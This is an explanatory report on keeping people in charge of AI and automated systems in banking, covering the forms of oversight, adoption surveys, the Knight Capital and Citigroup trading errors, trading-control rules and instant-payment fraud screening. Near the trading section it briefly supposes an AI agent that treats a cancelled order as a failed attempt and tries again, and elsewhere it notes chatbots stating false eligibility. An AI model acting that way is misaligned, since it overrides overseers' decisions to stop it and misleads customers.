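# Where banks should keep people in charge of AI: fast operations, emotionally sensitive contact and regulated decisions

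## What banks let AI do and what human oversight means

Human oversight of AI in banking is the work people do to approve, monitor, limit or reverse automated decisions about customers and their money. Banks automated decisions long before chatbots existed. Card terminals, for example, decline purchases without an employee reviewing them. But banks now give AI more kinds of work, and some of the newer systems take several steps before a person sees any of them. For each task, a bank has to decide whether a person must approve the AI's action beforehand or only monitor it, and whether the customer can reach a human.

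Keeping a person in the process takes time and adds wage costs, and someone in a hurry may approve mistakes. Adding people therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and much depends on exactly what the bank wants them to do.

### The work and the systems that do it

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes how financial firms use AI. In trading, firms use it to forecast volatility and find patterns in market data. The Board found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own, though firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. In fraud screening, models compare each payment with known patterns of theft. For identity checks, banks use AI to verify documents and match faces.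 One digital bank also analyses the background of the photo, because suspicious backgrounds can point to mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money.

Lenders use AI to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans, and to prepare decisions for a person to make. At one medium-sized commercial bank, a tool drafts the preliminary credit proposal for a small business in 15 minutes, which used to take staff more than a day. The bank said the tool was over 80% accurate at extracting financial data, so the person approving the proposal may still have many errors to find. Chatbots answer routine questions and accept requests for payments and loans. Lenders also use automated calls and messages to chase borrowers who have fallen behind.

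The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed financial firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 74% had at least begun to pilot AI for customer support, 57% for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk, and 52% for money-laundering and identity checks. About four in ten had done so for trading and portfolio analysis.

Banks use three kinds of system for this work, and a borrower who misses a loan instalment might encounter all three. One is a predictive model, which learns from past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that customers did or did not repay, and then scores new cases. Here the score estimates how likely the borrower is to miss the next instalment too, but it has no effect until a person or a rule acts on it.

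A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, which generates text. It can explain to the borrower what a payment holiday is, but it can also generate a fluent but false statement that she qualifies for one.

An AI agent works towards a goal it is given by breaking it into steps, using tools such as databases and payment systems, checking the results and changing course if necessary. To get the loan back on schedule, an agent could look up the borrower's income, choose a repayment plan, alter her direct debit and send the confirmation. If it misread her income at the start, every later step would rely on the wrong figure, and the bank might already have taken the money by the time anyone read the confirmation. Oversight is therefore more pressing with agents than with chatbots, because someone may have to undo an agent's actions rather than just check its text.

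### One payment under six forms of oversight

Suppose a customer tries to send £4,000 to a builder she has never paid, and the bank's fraud model gives the payment a high risk score. What happens next depends on the form of oversight the bank has chosen, and the Financial Stability Board describes six forms.

With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each AI decision before it takes effect. The £4,000 waits in a queue until an analyst releases or refuses it. The Board considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives the example of approving a health insurance claim. But a bank that handled a million payments a day would need more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts to spend one minute on each. If it sent only the 5,000 riskiest to analysts, eleven people could review them, but no person would review the other 995,000.

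So it matters what the person is approving. The Board describes a large international bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for signs of fraud. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule before it goes live. The Board calls this human-in-the-loop oversight. That is true of the rules, but it does not necessarily mean that an analyst looks at each payment a rule stops. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year.

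With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The Board's wording is a little looser and includes people who intervene only periodically, or when the system has low confidence in its output. In the example, the system holds the £4,000 without approval, and an analyst who sees the case can release it. This arrangement protects much better against false positives than against missed fraud. If the held payment was legitimate, the customer has lost some time. If the system had instead released a fraudulent payment, the money could be gone before the analyst stepped in, even if they acted just as promptly.

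The Board also lists *AI in the loop*, a confusing name for AI that helps people with monitoring. A second system monitors the fraud model and alerts staff when something looks wrong, such as the share of held payments doubling within an hour. The analyst sees a warning about several hundred payments like the customer's £4,000, not the individual payment. The Board expects firms to need this as they run more AI systems. It is hard to see how else a small team could monitor them all, but the team then depends on the second system to detect problems.

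With a *human in command*, people decide how much the AI may do but don't review each decision. Months before the customer pressed "send", managers may have decided that the model could hold a payment for up to a day but never close an account, and that any payment above £10,000 must go to an analyst. Her £4,000 payment is below that limit, so nobody reviews it unless she complains. The Board has this form in mind for highly autonomous systems, especially agents.

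A *kill switch* lets staff halt or restrict a system immediately. For example, if a software update causes the fraud model to hold every first payment to a builder, staff can shut the model down completely or return to human operation in stages. The Board counts both as kill switches. Someone must first notice the fault and have the authority to act on it. The bank also needs a backup, because without one it would have to either stop payments or let them through unscreened while the fraud model is off.

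The last form, *contestability*, lets the customer appeal to a person and obtain redress. The Board gives the example of an applicant who suspects that a loan was refused because of bias. In the builder example, the customer rings the bank, explains the situation, and reaches someone who can release the money. Customers can appeal only after the decision has taken effect, and only if they know that they can and have the patience to do it.

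A bank can use all six at once, and may well want several for fraud screening, but none of them helps much if the people involved cannot do the job. The Board calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". An analyst who has thirty seconds per case, no access to the customer's history and a bonus tied to the length of the queue does not meet that standard. The Board lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a common misconception about AI. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, strengthened the recommendations on agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

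### Three reasons for keeping people involved

The case for human oversight rests on speed, empathy and regulation. Each requires a different kind of oversight, though people often mistakenly treat them as the same.

Speed is the reason that comes up most in trading and payments. A faulty program can send thousands of orders while its supervisor is still reading the first alert. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that as decisions become more automated, errors get harder to detect and may spread faster across products and institutions. It makes the same argument about the code that AI now writes for financial firms, which is increasingly produced in too great a volume and too quickly for people to review manually. A pre-set limit, such as a maximum order size, works better here than a person watching a screen, because it blocks an action automatically. People still make the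 important decision when they set the limit beforehand, but the limit catches only the kinds of error they anticipated.

Emotionally sensitive contact needs a person in the conversation itself. An order limit can't help a widow who is trying to close her husband's account, or a man who has lost his job and is afraid to open the bank's letters. Regulators call customers vulnerable when circumstances such as illness, bereavement or debt make them more likely to be harmed. Most contact with a bank is not like this, and many people would rather ask a chatbot for their balance than wait on the phone. The bank therefore has to identify the conversations that need a person. It does this through escalation, which means passing a case from the AI to a person when a stated condition is met. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has praised one firm that keeps a live list of vulnerability signals,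 which its chatbot uses to flag people who may need a human adviser, as The Paypers reported in *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Such a list will probably work better for customers who sound distressed than for those who calmly mention a death in passing.

Regulation requires a person with authority. This can mean someone who can change a particular decision, for instance by reviewing a refused loan and granting it, or someone who is responsible for the whole system and may never see an individual application. The FCA gives senior managers the second kind of responsibility by holding them personally accountable for their firms' AI systems. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should bear primary responsibility for harm caused by AI, 38% of regulators chose the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of industry respondents. Firms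 most often preferred to decide case by case.

A bank that mixes up the reasons for keeping people in charge can spend a lot on oversight and get little for it. However kind and patient, a call handler who cannot change a credit decision is not giving the applicant a review. An executive accountable for a trading system cannot catch a bad order in the second it takes to execute. One event can raise all three problems. The £4,000 payment needs a decision within seconds, which only a machine can make. The customer, who may fear that somebody is emptying her account, needs to talk to a person who has permission to release the money.

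### How far banks have gone

The broadest recent evidence on adoption comes from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey published in April 2026. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 628 organisations: 203 fintechs (young, technology-led financial companies), 149 traditional institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators and central banks. Of the industry respondents, 52% were adopting AI agents, with 29% piloting them and 23% using them at scale. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%).

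These numbers need some care because firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, those keen on AI were perhaps more likely to reply, and over a third of the industry respondents had fewer than 50 employees. The 52% is therefore not a reliable guide to what a large high-street bank does.

In the same survey, 55% of firms named loss of human oversight as a leading risk, against 42% of regulators. Regulators were more likely to name gaps in governance and control (half of them, against 33% of firms) and models that nobody can explain (56%, against 37%). Both groups are probably concerned about the same problem, but firms see staff losing control of daily work, while regulators look for the structures that should prevent it.

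The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, with people handling critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. The survey also found that 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, which bears directly on oversight. The main reason was that they had bought models from outside.

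The Bank and the FCA repeated the survey in July 2026, with a closing date of 31 July (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank of England published the results on 26 October in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. The detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out.

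The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), adds that 2% of responding firms had given agents broad autonomy. The 2% figure from 2024 was a share of AI uses, not firms, so the two aren't directly comparable. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even when planned deployments were included.

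That restraint applies to agents, but in many banks older predictive models and fixed rules already stop a payment or turn down a loan before any member of staff has seen it.

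## Two trading errors: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Software that follows fixed rules also does much of the trading on the stock market, and two expensive errors show how much people can do when it trades at high speed. In 2012, forgotten code at Knight Capital, an American broker, traded shares for about 45 minutes without anyone approving each order, and cost the firm some $460 million. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London had to confirm an order before it went ahead, and did so even though it was thousands of times too big.

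Both firms were using conventional software, which followed rules that programmers had written, so neither case is an example of AI going wrong. They are relevant to AI because of the speed at which the errors happened, since a supervisor would have no more time to catch a bad order from a system that learns.

### How Knight lost $460 million

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated Knight's failure. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains its findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

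Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send out ten orders for 100 each, and then it had to stop. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares already bought to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything started the old function, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order had been filled.

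In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to begin on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, so that the flag would start only the new function. Staff began installing the update on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

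The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, when some early orders caused an internal system to send emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had plenty of time to act at this stage, but they had no reason to think the emails mattered.

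When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, 212 parent orders set off the old Power Peg code. The router turned them into millions of child orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades it couldn't match to a customer's order. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. No automatic control enforced the account's $2 million limit. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

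Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given the staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume during those 45 minutes and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors paid more for their shares, or received less, than they otherwise would have.

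### The price of five minutes

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, it would have lost some $50 million if a supervisor had taken five minutes to notice the problem and stop the router. Five minutes is not slow for someone who has to spot an odd number on a screen, rule out a display error and find a colleague with the authority to shut the router down. The average is only a rough guide, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares. Still, Knight would have lost a lot of money even if the supervisor had reacted within one minute.

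A pre-set limit could have stopped the router much sooner. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, at about $2.5 million a second. At that pace the router would have reached the account's $2 million limit in under a second. If Knight had connected the limit to the router so that a breach blocked further orders, it would have been left with roughly $2 million of unwanted shares. A 10% fall in their price would have cost it about $200,000.

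The limit has to be tight enough, though. The router would have taken more than three minutes to reach a limit of $500 million, and an alert supervisor could have stopped it almost as quickly. A cap on positions can block the orders that would lead to a loss, whereas a cap on losses takes effect only after the firm has lost money and the software has registered it. Banks have to work out similar trade-offs for instant payments, which they have only seconds to screen.

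### Citigroup's trader confirms the wrong order

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket of shares came to $444 billion, over 7,600 times the intended amount.

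The trader did check the size. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software had used a price of minus one instead. The field therefore showed minus 58,000,000, and the trader was expecting to see 58 million. Other fields gave the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from *soft blocks*, which a trader can dismiss. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, also investigated. Its *Final Notice* (2024) puts the number of hard-block warnings at 65, which leaves 646 that the trader could dismiss. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the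 list, and it showed only that the system couldn't calculate the total because market data was missing.

The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders, this time correctly, as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to give final confirmation.

The FCA followed the basket through Citigroup's systems:

| What happened | Number of stock orders | Value |
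|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Automatic controls thus stopped about 94% of the basket by value, while the human check stopped none of it. Citigroup avoided a far larger loss because its execution algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, in line with normal trading volumes. Even so, it was selling about $100 million of shares a minute. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close.

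This slower pace gave the trader time to find the mistake. At 09:07 they opened a risk screen for another reason and saw that Citigroup's position was hundreds of millions of dollars in the wrong direction and growing. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 09:10:30, almost 14 minutes after selling began. The error cost Citigroup $48 million.

Two teams were supposed to be watching as humans on the loop. The first was on leave, and eight minutes before the error it had handed over to a desk that normally monitored clients' trades. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds and didn't escalate them. As the market fell, its staff rang other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed the first team's stand-ins at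 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup had made it easy for traders to be careless. In November 2020, another trader on the same desk had closed a similar window and confirmed a faulty order. That trader told the firm that traders often saw these warnings because of problems with market data. Earlier that year, internal auditors had found that managers weren't monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks. People learn to dismiss warnings when most turn out to be harmless, and that is probably part of what happened here.

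The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire order, and Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error. Other limits existed but were too loose. The hard block on each stock order was set at $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic made markets volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for two years.

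The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, £61.6 million in total after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

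### Controls that don't need a person to approve each order

People cannot approve 1,500 trades a second, so trading firms use several controls that need human judgement either in advance or in an emergency. These controls fail in different ways.

*Staged deployment* means running a new or changed program on a small scale and watching it closely before expanding its use. Knight installed its update in stages, but this helped little because nobody checked each stage. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. Sending a small test order through each of the eight servers would probably have revealed it too.

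*Pre-trade limits* check each order against rules on price, size and value before it leaves the firm. They can also cap the firm's total exposure or the rate at which it sends orders. When set as hard blocks, they reject any order over the limit. This sometimes stops a large order that a client really wants, so firms are tempted to use soft blocks or set the limits high. A soft block puts a human in the loop, and so has the weakness that Citigroup discovered. A hard block can also be weak if the people it is meant to restrain can change it. The PRA found that traders in another part of Citigroup's London business changed the size limits on a quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

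The limit also needs to be the last step before orders reach the exchange. Knight checked orders before they reached its router, but the fault was in the router itself, and the checks after it were inadequate.

Firms may also want more than one safeguard. In early 2021, Citigroup staff switched off a check that another system was already performing, and a software bug also switched off several others, including the one that caught duplicate orders. That May, the firm began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Citigroup's monitoring team did not notice, because its alerts depended on a check that was no longer running. The exchange spotted the problem. Citigroup's staff cancelled the order 18 minutes later, by which time the software had generated over a million child orders.

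A *kill switch* cancels every order that hasn't yet been carried out. It can't reverse completed trades, so it helps less the longer staff wait to use it. They may well hesitate, because cutting off a busy broker also harms customers whose orders are valid. Knight's staff tried to repair the router before they stopped it, and a rule telling them to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have saved the firm a great deal of money.

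*Trading halts* are pauses that an exchange imposes when a share's price moves too far too quickly, giving people time to find out what has happened. They help everyone in the market, but they aren't designed to protect the firm that made the mistake. A firm that spreads a bad order over hundreds of stocks could lose a lot of money before any single price moves far enough to trigger a halt.

### What the rules require

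American brokers already had a legal duty to set such limits when Knight's router failed. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, or that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

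Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the rule. According to the SEC, the assessment didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he didn't notice. Knight had also been warned in October 2011, when a desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could also send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was far smaller than the trading loss, which had already given brokers a much stronger reason to install limits.

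The EU's rules cover more of a program's life. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires a firm to test a trading algorithm away from the live market and set limits before deploying it, including on the value and number of its orders. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment and review any material change before it goes live. Once a year the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. It must also have a kill switch to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, and it must know which algorithm and which trader or desk each order came from. That knowledge would have helped staff at Knight, who couldn't tell what was filling the account. The UK kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU.

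The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have arrangements for managing volatility, suspending a member's access and cancelling trades.

These rules do not require a person to approve each order. In human-oversight terms, they mostly call for a human in command, with a human on the loop as a second line of defence. How well they work therefore depends heavily on whether firms set sensible limits and keep them up to date.

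The best recent UK evidence on this is fairly encouraging. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and judged the pre-trade controls adequate at all of them. At many, an internal server checked each order and blocked any that broke a limit before it left the firm. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly and scrutinised small pilot trades before going further.

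Most of the weaknesses were in the human parts of the system. In some cases nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the limits, so a temporary 15% threshold could stay in place for two years. Some compliance staff poorly understood the controls they were supposed to challenge, and some firms tested their algorithms against too few market scenarios. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the FCA used attestations, a supervisory tool for making sure that a firm fixes its problems, with two of the ten firms. Ten firms is a small sample, and the review began with the firms' own assessments of themselves. It does not show how a large bank with dozens of connected systems would have performed.

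### What changes when AI agents trade

The Financial Stability Board found little sign of generative AI trading entirely on its own, but regulators have started to prepare for it. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued guidance for national supervisors, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which touches on AI. The guidance isn't binding, but *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat the guidance as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

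ESMA has clarified that trading still counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any feature of an order, such as its size, even when people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. The exceptions are programs that only route orders or process completed trades. A firm therefore can't escape the rules by having an employee click "approve" on whatever an AI agent proposes, which seems wise given Citigroup's 2022 error.

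Existing limits should work on an agent's orders just as they do on anyone else's, since an order for $444 billion of shares is too big no matter who or what created it. But an agent that misread a company announcement could send a series of orders of reasonable size and price. A size limit would restrict the damage without detecting the error.

Gong (*AI Agents in Financial Markets*, 2026) is more concerned about many firms using AI agents at once. He argues that the danger to markets depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how similar they are, how directly their decisions lead to trades, how much infrastructure they share and how well supervisors can see what they are doing. If agents at twenty firms relied on the same model and reacted to the same headline, they might all sell at once while each stayed within its own firm's limits. Probably only the exchange's trading halts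 would then slow them down. Gong expects that in the near term firms will mostly give agents narrow roles under human supervision, and some may require a person to approve trades above a threshold. His argument is plausible but largely theoretical. The paper's empirical part examines how share prices reacted to announcements about AI agents, and he acknowledges that it doesn't validate his full model.

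Testing is likely to get harder as well. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same situation a second time, so a successful pilot trade is weaker evidence that the next trade will succeed. The FCA found that firms using other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor to run simulations, and that some didn't properly understand how those algorithms were developed. A firm that bought an agent could easily have the same problems.

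Stopping an agent could also take more than cancelling its orders. At Citigroup, the selling ended when the trader cancelled one basket. An agent that still had its goal and market access might treat the cancellation as a failed attempt and try again, so staff would need to be able to revoke that access at the same time.

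## Screening instant payments for fraud in ten seconds

Citigroup's trader could still cancel most of a mistaken order almost 14 minutes after the selling began. A bank that sends an instant payment in euros has ten seconds in total, barely enough time for an analyst to open the case.

Software therefore has to make the decision, and it may release money to a criminal or stop a payment that an honest customer needs to make. UK law lets banks hold a suspicious payment for several days, which is long enough for somebody to ring the customer. But a longer hold does more harm to a customer whose payment was genuine.

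### How an instant payment travels

An instant payment, or instant credit transfer, is a bank transfer that goes through immediately at any hour of any day. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) sets out the steps for making one. Suppose the customer who wanted to pay her builder £4,000 lived in Lyon and was sending €4,000 instead.

A customer types in her builder's name and account number. Her bank asks the builder's bank whether the two match, and must tell her the result before she can authorise the payment. If the name is wrong, the bank warns her that the money may go to somebody else. If it is nearly right, the bank shows her the name on the account. She can go ahead either way, because banks may not use this check to stop a customer from authorising a payment.

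The ten seconds begin when her bank receives the order. The bank immediately checks that she has enough money, reserves or debits the €4,000 and sends the payment to the builder's bank. That bank must make the money available to the builder and confirm this within the ten seconds. If no confirmation arrives in time, her bank must immediately restore her account to what it was before.

Banks in the euro area have had to receive instant payments since 9 January 2025, and to send them and offer the name check since 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until 9 January 2027 to receive instant payments in euros and until 9 July 2027 to send them. A bank may no longer charge more for an instant transfer than for an ordinary one. Instant payments reached roughly 30% of the EU's credit transfer volume in 2025, according to a consultant in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR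 change for fraud prevention* (2026).

An analyst checking the €4,000 payment would have to open the case, read the customer's payment history and probably phone her. Even if she answered immediately, the ten seconds would be over before she had explained who the builder was. The two banks also need part of that time to exchange messages.

EU lawmakers had already faced this problem with sanctions lists, which name people whose assets banks must freeze. Many banks compared the payer and payee of every transfer with the lists. This flagged a very large number of payments, most of which involved nobody on the lists. Banks had no time to establish this for instant payments, so they rejected them. The EU now requires banks that offer instant payments to compare their customers with its asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and forbids them to repeat the comparison while an instant payment is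 under way. Staff can then check whether a customer merely shares a name with someone on a list before that customer tries to pay anyone. Fraud checks are much harder to do in advance, because a suspicious payment may come from a customer with a clean record.

### From the score to the decision

The EU is about to replace its broader payments law. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from April, lists the data that banks may use to screen payments for fraud. The payer's bank can consider the amount, the time, the payee's account, and the customer's past payments, usual behaviour, current device and internet address, as well as warnings from other banks. The payee's bank knows the history of the receiving account. Both banks would have to screen the payment before the payee can use the money.

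A model combines this data into a risk score. The bank sets a threshold, and the software treats any payment that scores above it as suspicious. People are therefore in command of the system without being in the loop for each payment.

The €4,000 payment to the builder might get a high fraud score because the customer has never paid this account and rarely sends so much. But she is at home, on her own phone, and has passed every security check. All of this would also be true if a fraudster had talked her into paying. Scams in which the victim authorises the transfer, known as authorised push payment fraud, account for about 70% of fraud volume in credit transfers, according to the consultant in The Paypers. Checking for a stolen password or an unfamiliar device does little to detect these scams. The banks may learn more from the receiving account, for example if it is new and its owner empties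 it after every deposit.

Once the software has a score, it has four choices.

| Choice | What happens to the €4,000 | When a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Release | It reaches the builder within ten seconds | Afterwards, when the money may have gone |
| Refuse | It stays with the customer | Afterwards, by clearing her to send it again |
| Warn | Nothing, until the customer decides | Before she authorises the payment |
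| Hold | Neither she nor the builder can use it | Before the payment goes, if the law allows enough time |

Bank staff can examine an order before the money moves only if the bank holds the payment, and the ten-second rule leaves no time for that. In effect, the software can either release an instant payment or refuse it. The Council of the EU's compromise text reflects this. It would require a bank to suspend any payment that it had "objectively justified reasons" to suspect. The bank would also have to try to contact the customer about a suspended ordinary transfer, but not about an instant payment, which it would judge from its monitoring and whatever else it already knew. Within ten seconds of receiving the order, it would have to tell the customer that it had refused the payment, why, and how to get the decision corrected. A payment would not count as suspicious merely because it was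 unusual, and a failed name check would not be sufficient grounds for refusal.

Warnings are more flexible, because the bank can show them before the customer authorises the payment and the ten seconds begin. The customer can take an hour to think, or ring the bank. But if a warning appeared on every payment to a new builder or plumber, customers would soon close it without much thought, as Citigroup's traders did with theirs.

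Customers in the European Union can also cap their instant payments, per day or per transaction. Banks must offer this option and must not execute an instant payment that exceeds the cap. With a cap of €1,000, the bank would not have sent the €4,000. But the customer can raise the cap at any time, and a fraudster on the phone can talk her through doing so.

A bank might also refuse the instant payment and invite the customer to send an ordinary transfer, which doesn't have to arrive until the end of the next business day. That would give an analyst several hours to review the payment, but the builder would be paid late.

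### Why most flagged payments are genuine

In an illustrative example, a bank handles 1,000,000 instant payments in a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model catches 160 of these and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,800 genuine payments, or about 5,000. Only about 3% of the roughly 5,160 flagged payments are therefore fraudulent.

A model that clears 99.5% of genuine payments still wrongly flags about 25 of them for every fraudulent payment, because there are about 5,000 genuine payments for each fraudulent one.

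If each review took ten minutes, the bank would need about 860 staff hours to review one day's flags, or 108 people working eight-hour shifts. Since instant payments don't stop at night, an average of 36 reviewers would have to be at work at any moment. They would spend more than five hours for each fraud in the queue, and would never see the 40 frauds the model missed.

The bank can shorten the queue by raising the threshold, but then it misses more fraud. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows, whose figures are also invented, show what might happen at different thresholds.

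| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Genuine payments flagged | Share of flags that are fraud | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 80 | 1,000 | 11% | 190 hours |
| Middle | 160 | 40 | 5,000 | 3% | 860 hours |
| Low | 180 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.9% | 3,360 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 40 more frauds but disturbs 4,000 more honest customers, or 100 for each extra fraud caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches only 20 more and disturbs another 15,000, or 750 for each. The higher thresholds already catch the frauds that are easiest to spot, so catching each further one means disturbing more honest customers.

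Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve this, because under the ten-second rule even 108 of them would be looking at payments that the software had already released or refused. They couldn't stop a fraudulent payment, but they could clear a customer to try again, warn the receiving bank about a mule account or tell the model's developers which flags were wrong.

### The UK's 72-hour delay

UK banks can get that time. The law normally gives them until the end of the next business day to complete a transfer, although many arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The Treasury's explanatory memorandum, reproduced by Better Regulation, describes this as up to a further 72 hours. Weekends don't count, so a payment ordered on a Thursday could wait until the end of the following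 Wednesday.

The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains when a bank can take extra time over a payment. The payment must be in sterling and stay within the UK, and the payer must have authorised it. Card payments that the shop initiates don't qualify. The bank must also establish, by the end of the next business day, reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

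To have reasonable grounds, the bank needs some objective facts rather than speculation, but it doesn't have to know that the payment is fraudulent. A flag from the illustrative model would probably not be enough by itself, because 97% of its flags are wrong. A person or a better test would have to narrow down the 5,160 cases on the first day. The FCA treats an unusual payment as a reason to ask questions, since many customers have good reasons for erratic spending.

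The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank, and decide whether to go ahead. It can't hold every suspicious payment for four days as a matter of policy. Once it establishes that a payment should go through, it must send it. By the end of the next business day, it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reason and anything it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful, for instance because it would tip off a money launderer, or the bank has come to suspect that she is involved in the fraud.

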